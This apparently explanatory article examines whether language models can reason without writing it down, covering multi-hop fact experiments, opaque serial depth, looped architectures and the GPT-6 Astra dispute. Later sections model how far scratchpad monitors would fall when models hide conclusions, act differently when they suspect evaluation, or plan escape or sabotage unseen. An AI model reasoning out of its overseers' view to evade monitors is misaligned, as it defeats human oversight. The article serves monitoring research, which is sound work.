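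The network needed practice using each fact as the second step. For some practised facts, the researchers removed the training questions that used them as the second step but kept those that used them as the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, but answered other questions as well as before.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to how the layers divide the work. When a question asks for one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word, so training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look those facts up. But in a two-step question, the lower layers find the first fact and the upper layers have to look up the second. The measurements fit this account. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the final layer's output almost perfectly from layer 5, so the upper layers were doing little more than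 converting a finished answer. The formula worked much less well for two-step questions.

The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. The network became much better at using these facts as the second step, although it had seen no new two-step questions. They also built a looped network whose bottom four and top four layers share the same weights. The result of the first pass goes through the same layers again, so the layers that find the first fact can also find the second. This network succeeded on all four kinds of question in the table.

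The failures that Balesni and colleagues found fit this pattern. Their models learned that Hay was born in Showing, but no training question used that fact as its second step. Even the layers that the researchers trained on birthplaces learned them from the written word "Hay". Balesni and colleagues suspect that when a network retrieves "Hay" as the answer to a question about Russ, the resulting vector is suited to output and doesn't work well as input for another lookup.

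Ye and colleagues' network also shows why looking for intermediate answers inside a model can be misleading. During the memorisation stage, before the network could answer new two-step questions, the logit lens already recovered 92.1% of the intermediate answers that came from practised facts. The network improved only when its vectors for the same intermediate answer became similar across different questions and it had also learned the second step. Ye and colleagues regard their results as preliminary guidance for large language models, whose knowledge is much richer and messier.

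### Real facts without easy shortcuts

Success on real facts is harder to interpret, because a model may not need both steps. It might have memorised the full answer from a web page about Yoko Ono, or it might guess a famous wife whenever a question asks about a singer's spouse. To filter out guesses, Balesni and colleagues left out part of each question and dropped the question if the model still got the answer right. For "Imagine", that would mean asking only about "the spouse of the performer". They tested 19 models this way, the newest from 2025. All did better with a scratchpad, and many got no questions right in most categories when they had to answer immediately.

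Memorisation is harder to exclude. Sohee Yang and colleagues, cited by Balesni and colleagues, found that memorised answers could explain much, but not all, of the success on real two-step questions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic found both internal pathways that went through the two steps and shortcuts that skipped the first. A model that has memorised the combined answer stores it as a separate fact, so correcting one of the underlying facts may not correct the answer.

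A set of questions from January 2026 joins facts that have little to do with each other, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but there is little reason for anyone to have written the two facts together. A three-step question asks for the state flower of the *n*th US state to join the union, where *n* is Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

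Other precautions make guessing less likely to work. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. No question uses the same kind of lookup twice. The set also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president". That phrase appears next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may treat it as another way of writing the name, which would leave the question with only one real step.

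The models could use no scratchpad, and any words before the answer made it wrong.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at about chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Even the lower scores on two-step questions are well above chance. Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, at least for the related model Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of the separate facts and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly with a scratchpad.

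Gemini's results are slightly less certain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. The test relied on a workaround and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected, but the 20-token limit on each reply would have left little room for it. Gemini also failed on four-step questions, which should have been easy for a model with a hidden scratchpad.

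Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, for no clear reason. A single percentage therefore doesn't measure how many steps a model can take in general.

A related test separates the number of facts from the number of steps. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 models would still be unable, without a scratchpad, to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right in all 128 attempts. A network can look up the two numbers in parallel and then add them. On a larger set of similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The two sets used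 slightly different facts, but the extra lookup at the end evidently made the task far harder.

Recalling facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included a table for every step, such as a list of all the relevant Nobel laureates by year, and repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It could evidently take four steps in a row when it only had to match table entries instead of retrieving facts from its weights.

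### Why invented facts fail and real ones succeed

The failure with Russ and Hay is compatible with the success on Tesla's age. Balesni and colleagues' models met each invented fact in 30 similar wordings during a short round of finetuning. Pretraining presents the fact that element 86 is radon in textbooks, tables and quizzes, and probably in passages where the reader must first work out which number is meant. If large models learn as the small networks did, such passages give the upper layers the practice they need. This would also explain why Llama could get from the invented Nadia to the release year of Scala, since the second step was a familiar fact. (Feng and colleagues' idea of extractive structures, which form in pretraining and can then be used on new facts, leads to much the same prediction.)

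This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has traced which passages in a large model's pretraining data gave it this ability. It also can't fully explain the differences between models. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on the same kind of question where Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%, though the pretraining data of both would have included the common facts many times. Newer models seem to be better at combining facts in general. The strongest model that Balesni and colleagues tested on pairs of invented facts was GPT-4o, so their result does not show that current models would fail.

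The ability may also appear late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models a prompt containing three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year that took two steps to answer. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50% only when the prompt contained no other text. Llama 3 8B, a model of about the same size, did beat chance on Balesni and colleagues' questions when the facts were in the prompt, so size alone does not determine whether a model has the ability.

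The results suggest that a model may need to write down its reasoning to combine two newly learned facts, but not to combine familiar ones. Questions about trivia may therefore understate how much reasoning a monitor could miss. The facts an agent would need to exploit a flawed test are often in its prompt, as Balesni and colleagues note, or prominent in what it learned. They are also more likely to be closely related than Tesla's age and the atomic number of radon. However, working out a plan takes much more than recalling two facts in a row.

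### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, Rohan Subramani tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, most of them multi-step questions. The models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for both. Subramani ran each prompt at least 20 times on each model, collecting 540 answers per model.

One group of questions clearly shows how accuracy falls as the chain of facts grows. The shortest question asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. A longer version replaces "Belgrade" with the capital furthest down the Danube. The next describes the Danube as the longest river through the German city of Ulm, and the last describes Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

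| The question starts from | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can manage two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. But the test is small and informal, with no error bars, and some of its labels for the number of steps may be off by one. The questions in the table are among those Subramani found most instructive, and Astra may have skipped a step on some of them. Astra probably hadn't memorised the answers, because many of the questions were new.

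Even so, Astra failed on questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes. It can solve competition mathematics problems that take people much longer, but this does not mean that it can do every kind of thinking that takes people that long without writing. Long chains of lookups seem especially hard for it.

Subramani suspects that Astra's progress comes from a looped design. Looping would give the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers and let it pass much more information from one round to the next than a single written token can hold. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a looped network could use facts as a second step without having practised them in that position. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model and not to looping, but replies that greater intelligence must still work through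 some mechanism.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, is more cautious about the press reports on Astra's design and thinks a journalist may have misunderstood the technique. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, which a larger model could also do with more ordinary layers. Reusing layers does not in itself stop a model from writing down its reasoning.

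## How much reasoning fits between written words

A network can take more steps before each token if it has more layers or runs the same layers repeatedly. In either case, researchers can calculate from the network's design the maximum number of sequential steps, without running the model. Finding out how much reasoning a model fits into those steps requires experiments.

### Why a forward pass has a limit

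A forward pass takes a huge amount of arithmetic, but most of it happens in parallel. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but only three rounds if several additions can happen at once. The first round adds four pairs, the second adds the results in two pairs, and the third adds the last two numbers. A layer of a large network does millions of multiplications and additions in fewer than a hundred such rounds.

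Attention doesn't remove the limit. It lets the network read its vectors for earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what the layer below it produced for those tokens. Information can therefore move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but not back down. For example, if layer 50 computes a result while processing one token, layer 51 can use it for later tokens, but layer 3 can't.

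Only written tokens go back to the first layer, which is why Korbak and colleagues describe the scratchpad as working memory. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can go through all its layers 1,000 times in a row, building each time on what it wrote before. The number of layers still limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in a row between one token and the next.

A token also holds very little information. One chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 131,000 bits. The model therefore has to compress whatever it carries forward into a few words, which a monitor can read.

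There is some theoretical reason to think the limit matters for planning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that some problems are easy for a computer that can take many steps in a row but, under widely believed conjectures, impossible to solve in very few steps, even with a lot of parallel work. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions with uncertain results. However, the theory describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't establish whether a particular plan would fit into one forward pass of a particular model.

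### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a number, the opaque serial depth. They treat the model's computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations connected by wires. Each operation either combines two numbers, as addition does, or transforms one, for example by replacing it with zero if it is negative. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. The depth of a function *f* is then

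Depth(*f*) = the smallest depth of any circuit of reasonable size that computes *f*.

"Reasonable size" means that the number of operations is at most polynomial in the number of weights in the network. Without this condition, one could replace any network with a table that lists the right output for every possible input. Such a table would be fairly shallow but far too large to build.

The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that a person could interpret, usually the tokens. If *f*ᵤ is the part of the computation that produces point *u* from the interpretable points before it, then

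opaque serial depth = the largest Depth(*f*ᵤ) over all interpretable points *u*.

A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output shows how depth is counted. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and sets negative results to zero, which takes two steps. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and sets negative results to zero, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

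Circuit depth is given as an upper bound because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest is usually impractical. For Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Larger models often have wider layers, which add a lot of parallel computation but very little depth.

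Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a slightly different version of the measure. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research, where they work, gives the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17).

The width is how many numbers each token's vector contains, the context length is how many tokens the network processes, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms are there because adding a long list of numbers in pairs takes about log₂ as many rounds as there are numbers. For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), the depth is about

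60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Running the same 60 layers twice before each token doubles the depth to 10,320 steps. Doubling the width would add only 240 steps, and doubling the context length only 60. These figures are not comparable with those for Gemma 3, because Redwood counts any operation on two numbers as one step, which can give a lower depth for the same network.

### What the number leaves out

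The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or by looking at how developers trained the model. A model that learned to imitate human writing will probably use words in their ordinary senses.

Redwood uses a permissive version of the second approach. A model's text counts as interpretable if the model learned the meanings of its tokens in pretraining and developers have not since added tokens without human meanings or changed the network to treat its text as another kind of data. The rule allows ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the scratchpad illegible. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese would count as interpretable, and so would a much less legible scratchpad. Developers can therefore calculate the depth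 before they train a model, but the depth can stay the same while the scratchpad becomes useless to a monitor.

The measure also excludes reasoning during training. Training repeatedly passes information from a network's output back to its earlier layers, so counting it would give every model an enormous depth. Redwood counts changes to the weights only if they happen while the model is working on an answer. Opaque serial depth therefore limits the latent reasoning a model can do while answering, such as working out Taylor Swift's birth year to identify a Nobel laureate, but not what it may have concluded during training.

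Even for latent reasoning, depth sets only an upper limit on how much reasoning a network can do. A network with room for 5,160 steps in a row may use most of them on routine work such as interpreting the question, and nobody knows how many it takes to consider one move in a plan. Training can also help a network do more within the same depth. Redwood mentions a 2024 method that trains a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in a single forward pass, which shortens its scratchpad without changing its depth.

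### Looped networks and networks that pass on internal states

Raschka explains looping with the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. A token's vector goes through 22 blocks of layers and then through the same 22 again. The model takes about as much computation to run as one with 44 different blocks, but about half as much memory to store. The developers found that a third round helped only a little and made training slower and less stable. Ouro, another looped model, runs 48 blocks four times.

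Some looped networks can vary the number of rounds. In a research model from 2025, whoever runs it can choose to repeat the looped blocks 8, 32 or 64 times for each token. The model's performance on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight rounds, but its mathematics and programming benefited from more. Another 2025 study found that looping barely changed how much a network could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics. Looping seems to give a model more time to use what it already knows.

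A looped network isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one. Redwood points out that a developer could replace 120 different layers with 60 that run twice, leaving the depth about the same. A looped network also still writes a token after its last loop and has to start the next one from that token and what attention can retrieve. The extra reasoning happens before each token, so it can't continue indefinitely without passing through text.

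A network that passes internal states from token to token doesn't have this restriction. In Coconut, a design from Meta, the model can feed its final vector straight back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If it does this 1,000 times, the passes form one long chain with no text in between. The table applies this to the 60-layer example.

| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
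| 60 layers, run once per token | 5,160 |
| The same layers, run twice per token | 10,320 |
| The same layers, run eight times per token | 41,280 |
| Internal state passed on through 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |

For comparison, among open models with a written scratchpad, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. The depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years because developers have mostly given them longer scratchpads instead.

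If a model passes its internal state from one token to the next, having it also write text does not reduce the depth of reasoning it can do without writing it down. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, writes ordinary tokens but also mixes the final vector for each token into the input for the next, so its reasoning can bypass a scratchpad that may look normal. Raschka reports that a small model of this kind wrote shorter scratchpads on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions. The experiment didn't test whether the shorter scratchpads were less faithful.

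A model's description may not make clear which kind of network it is. Mamba, for example, usually carries an internal state from token to token, but the same result can be computed largely in parallel. Redwood therefore classifies it as only moderately deeper than a standard transformer. A model with a memory of stored vectors that it can read, process and write back has no fixed limit on its depth, because each conversation can build on results from earlier ones that people can't read.

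Text diffusion models produce many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. If only text passes between rounds, their opaque serial depth is no more than that of one round. But a reader may learn much less about the model's reasoning from a series of half-finished drafts than from a scratchpad where the model works through a problem in order. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that opaque serial depth doesn't capture this difference.

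### What models do without a scratchpad

Opaque serial depth sets a limit, but only tests can show how close a model comes to it. Adding filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots or a counting sequence, can help a model that must answer immediately. These tokens add no layers, so the network can take hardly any more steps in a row. But they allow more parallel work, because each extra token has its own vector in every layer, where the network can store partial results.

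Wei and colleagues' row of dots did little for 2022 models, but the count from 1 to 300 clearly helped Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with two-step questions. The tasks differed, so this is not a clean comparison over time. The gain from the count does show that a model can use text for computation unrelated to the text's meaning. A monitor may therefore understand every word of a bland passage and still miss what the network was computing while processing it.

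Mathematics is a better test of longer reasoning than trivia because it depends less on whether the model knows an obscure fact. AISI measures the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long they would take a strong student. On this measure, GPT-6 Astra reaches about 40 minutes without written working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

According to 凤凰网科技, both times are estimates of how hard the problems are. They don't mean that Astra thinks for 40 minutes or goes through the same steps as a student. A student may spend half an hour on approaches that lead nowhere, while a network might try several in parallel or find the right one immediately. The measure also depends on the kind of problem. A person can do a long multiplication on paper in a few minutes, but it might be harder for a model to do in one go than a problem that needs a clever idea and little calculation.

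The measure is most useful for comparing models on the same kind of problem. By that standard the improvement is large, and much larger than any increase in depth that OpenAI has acknowledged. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, most of the improvement since GPT-4 probably came from making better use of each step, although a deeper network may be able to solve some problems that a shallower one can't.

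Part of the explanation seems to be better pretraining. Developers measure how well a pretrained model predicts text by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity before further training were better at reasoning without a scratchpad. Some changes to the architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models had a different effect, and could make models better at controlling what they wrote in their scratchpads.

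A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this relationship. It is only a correlation, and models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and trained on more data. But pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so if the correlation holds, developers will keep improving models' ability to reason without writing even if they don't change the architecture.

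### The dispute over Astra's design

In early September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used looped layers and that this could obscure its reasoning. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, and accounts differ on whether it has confirmed the looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, treats the looping as fact and says that OpenAI researchers described its use as limited so that the reasoning would stay legible. Raschka considers looping highly likely but says OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

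Pachocki's statement about depth fits either account, since running every layer of a GPT-4-sized network twice would double its depth, as would using twice as many ordinary layers. If Pachocki was counting the whole chain between readable tokens, the statement seems to rule out a design like Coconut, which would reach far more than twice GPT-4's depth after even a few steps. Astra writes scratchpads that OpenAI's monitors read, so Kahn is wrong to suggest that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer.

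Doubling the depth by looping is a tiny increase compared with the thousandfold increase that passing on internal states could bring. But Redwood estimates that this doubling would be equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models with scratchpads.

Pachocki denied that architectural changes were why monitoring was getting harder. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published a few days later, gave three other reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

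AISI's tests give some support to the second reason. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their scratchpads when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without instructions.

The third reason matters most for latent reasoning. Pachocki describes scratchpad monitoring as a way to watch the extra ability a model gains from writing out its reasoning. It was not meant to reveal what the model can do without writing. If better pretraining increases what a model can do in a single forward pass, more of its ability falls outside what this monitoring was meant to cover, even if everything in the scratchpad is accurate.

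This explanation doesn't rule out a role for looping. Raschka describes a study in which looped networks predicted text as well as ordinary ones with roughly 7% to 18% less training compute. Looping could therefore lower a model's perplexity, which would look like the result of better pretraining. draganover argues that looping can also add to a model's ability to reason without writing. Redwood says it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the reason.

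Raschka is more sceptical that looping is to blame and thinks Astra's scratchpads may be shorter because it is a more capable model that makes fewer mistakes. Raschka notes that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and doubts that anyone is strongly concerned about Sol being so much less interpretable. But even if Sol writes less only because it is more capable, a monitor has less to read, and given OpenAI's 2025 results on model size and scratchpad length, Sol may well be somewhat harder to monitor.

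Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on its measure of depth, was worried about the ability itself. Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Pachocki's figure for the depth does not resolve that concern, because a model can get better at using the depth it has. Greenblatt and Pachocki disagree less on this point than the argument over looping suggests, since Pachocki also writes in the essay that models have become much smarter without written reasoning.

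Other critics were more concerned about the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, made the same point to Pachocki and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. If a network can vary its number of rounds, going from two to eight may take only a different setting and more computing power.

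## What scratchpad monitoring would miss

A monitor can catch a harmful plan in the scratchpad if the model has to write the plan down, or happens to. But models can also act on conclusions they never write down, so some misbehaviour could leave nothing suspicious in the text. The amount of such misbehaviour is much harder to estimate, because most of the evidence for unwritten conclusions comes from harmless tests, such as getting a model to answer in German.

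### Four routes to a German answer

Suppose someone asks a model in English about the weather, and the model answers in German. The prompt names only the fictitious company behind the model. The answer depends on two facts, as in one of Berglund and colleagues' tests: the company's chatbot is Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German. The model could have combined these facts in four ways.

| Where the facts are | Where the model combines them | What a monitor can read before the answer |
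|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | In the scratchpad | Both facts, their source and the inference |
| In the weights | In the scratchpad, after recalling each fact in writing | Both facts and the inference, but not their source |
| In the weights | In a forward pass | Nothing about German, or only the decision to use it |
| In the weights, as a finished conclusion | During training | Nothing about German, or only the decision to use it |

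When both facts are in the prompt and the model writes out the inference, the monitor can check everything, including whether the model misread the prompt. When the model recalls the facts from its weights but still writes them down, the monitor can follow the inference but can't see where the facts came from. The model might have learned about Pangolin from a product manual or from a joke. (By Evans's definition, this case is not out-of-context reasoning.)

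The monitor sees a German answer after a scratchpad that is empty or only about the weather, whether the model combines the facts in a forward pass or had already combined them during training. The difference matters more to the developer. If the developer retrains the model to associate Pangolin with French, a model that combines the facts each time should switch to French, while one that has stored the conclusion might continue answering in German.

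The monitor can still notice the German in the answer, however the model arrived at it. This case is easy because the conclusion makes the answer look odd. But a model that had wrongly concluded that nobody needed a certain set of files might just delete them, which would look like ordinary tidying.

Finetuned models draw simple conclusions without writing them down, and those conclusions change their behaviour. This is a strong argument that scratchpad monitoring can miss simple inferences, but the experiments don't establish that serious misbehaviour works the same way. They mostly involve one fact or one habit, whereas sabotaging a project takes many decisions that depend on each other. In a real run, the model would probably write down much of its reasoning but leave some conclusions unwritten. A monitor could then read most of the reasoning and still miss the assumption that explained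 what the model did.

### How far detection would fall

Let *f* be the share of bad runs whose scratchpads contain nothing that would alert a monitor. In those runs the monitor has only the actions to go on. Overall,

detection = (1 − *f*) × rate with telling text + *f* × rate from actions alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor catches 90% of bad runs when the text reveals them and 50% when it has to rely on actions. If *f*, the share of bad runs where it has to rely on actions, is 0.2, the overall detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If *f* is 0.6, the rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

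| *f* | Detection | Caught runs that have telling text | Missed runs that have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 88% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 55% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 100% |

The two right-hand columns show that a developer who estimates *f* only from the runs a monitor has caught will underestimate it, and so think scratchpads are more revealing than they are. When *f* is 0.6, only 40% of bad runs have telling text, but 55% of the caught ones do.

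The two detection rates are plausible. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a test with Astra as the monitor, at a threshold that gave 1.5% false alarms. Astra caught 99% of the bad cases when it could read the other model's scratchpad and actions, and 54% when it could read only the actions. With these rates, overall detection would be 0.90 when *f* is 0.2 and 0.72 when *f* is 0.6.

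The formula treats actions as equally revealing in all bad runs, but the actions might be subtler in runs with bland scratchpads. A bland scratchpad might even lead a monitor to rate the actions as less suspicious than it would have if it had seen them alone. *f* also includes runs where the harmful act took hardly any thought or the scratchpad left out something the model could have written, so it doesn't measure out-of-context reasoning alone.

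Developers can influence *f* through training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list several kinds of training that can make scratchpads less informative, including training for brevity and out-of-context generalisation from synthetic documents. They then tried to reverse the damage with an extra round of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes several scratchpads, each followed by an answer. The reward for a scratchpad is

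(1 / answer length) × [ln *P*(answer | its own scratchpad) − ln(average *P*(answer | scratchpad) over all the scratchpads for that question)].

A scratchpad gets a high reward if it makes the answer that followed it much more likely than the other scratchpads do. A scratchpad that would suit any answer gets no reward. The training concentrates on the least informative scratchpads. A penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given text, and so from giving words private meanings. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to write shorter scratchpads. On a set of science questions, the extra training then recovered 56% of the loss in average monitorability, as rated by another model, and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

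This should lower *f*, but it doesn't make a model explain why it gives an answer. "I will answer in German" predicts a German answer, so a model could earn the reward without mentioning the company or Pangolin.

### What a model knows about its own situation

Researchers worry most about unwritten conclusions about the model itself, such as that it is an AI, that someone is testing it, or that its developers may retrain it. They usually call this knowledge situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides it into knowing one's own identity and abilities, recognizing circumstances such as testing or real use, and being able to act sensibly on both.

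A model could draw these conclusions from its pretraining data, which probably includes many research papers, news stories and online discussions about how companies train and test language models. The premises are scattered, like the distances to City 50337, but they are worded in many different ways, and varied wording helped in the chatbot and cake experiments. Berglund and colleagues invented Pangolin with this possibility in mind. A model that learns to behave like Pangolin from documents about it is a harmless stand-in for one that learns from documents how people treat AI models and adjusts its behaviour to suit.

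A model's conclusion that it is being tested is especially troublesome because it could affect the results of any test, including tests of monitorability. If the model behaves better after reaching that conclusion, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Researchers can at least see the problem if the model mentions the test in its scratchpad. In experiments that Evans lists under out-of-context reasoning, finetuning a model on documents about its own training changed its behaviour, in some conditions even when the model wrote no reasoning.

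The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, measures some of this knowledge. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), SAD tests, among other things, whether a model can report facts about itself, recognise text it wrote, identify whether it is in real use and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that one part of the dataset tests whether a model can recognise an evaluation.

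*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example of an instruction that depends on self-knowledge. The prompt asks for German if the reader is an AI and for English otherwise. The rule is in the prompt, but the fact that the reader is an AI has to come from training. A model can combine the two and reply in German without writing "I am an AI".

A high score on SAD would show that a model has the premises and can use them when a question calls for it, but not that it uses them unprompted or for anything bad. SAD therefore can't supply a value for *f*. Much self-knowledge is useful, since a model that knows it can't open a web page is less likely to pretend that it did. A newer test, *AwarenessBench* (2026), covers 15 abilities, including judging whether the model is currently in finetuning, evaluation or real use.

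Another approach is to count how often models say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) did this for several models by searching their outputs and, where available, their scratchpads. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility. But AISI could not read GPT-5's scratchpads, and the model writes little when it uses tools, so the lack of mentions is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. The count can also overstate suspicion, because models often mention that a scenario might be a test and later treat it as real.

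### Whether long plans still need writing

The best argument for scratchpad monitoring is still that any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through text, and the worst harms probably involve long chains. Korbak and colleagues expected monitoring to cover fewer tasks as models learned to do more complex reasoning internally, and Astra's results in mathematics without written working suggest that this is happening.

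*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers more than mathematics, with 37 sets of tasks that range from puzzles to programming. It estimates the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that Astra gets right 50% of the time without a scratchpad. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so there were too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The tasks that need only a short answer gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, which the post doesn't treat as reliable. Adding ten hypothetical sets of much longer tasks, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the same calculation gives a horizon of only about a minute and a half.

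Readers of the post disagreed about what this means for monitoring. One thought even four minutes of human planning would be enough to consider whether to escape. Another doubted that up to an hour was enough for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if AI companies were moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning. Both may be right, since forming an intention takes much less reasoning than planning how to carry it out.

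A model may also need a scratchpad for a task but not for the part that a monitor is checking. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on difficult medical diagnoses. They used Guan and colleagues' calculation for hints to estimate the minimum share of correct answers that depended on one piece of information, such as the patient's sex. A monitorable model should mention the patient's sex in at least that share of the scratchpads that lead to a correct answer. For example, if the share is 20% but only 1% of those scratchpads mention the patient's sex, the score is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, where 1 is a pass.

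The researchers also looked separately at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a scratchpad, to rule out that it already knew the answer and wrote a justification afterwards. In these cases, the patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of correct answers and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The scratchpads almost never mentioned either influence.

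Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing four levels of need. The table applies them to a monitor that checks whether a patient's age affected the diagnosis.

| What the model needs the scratchpad for | Example | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make without writing | Monitoring can fail |
| Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in one forward pass | Monitoring can fail |
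| Handling the influence itself | Age slightly biases many of the written steps | Monitoring can fail |
| Many forward passes in a row spent mainly on the influence | The model has to reason at length about age | Nearly perfect in what was probably the only test |

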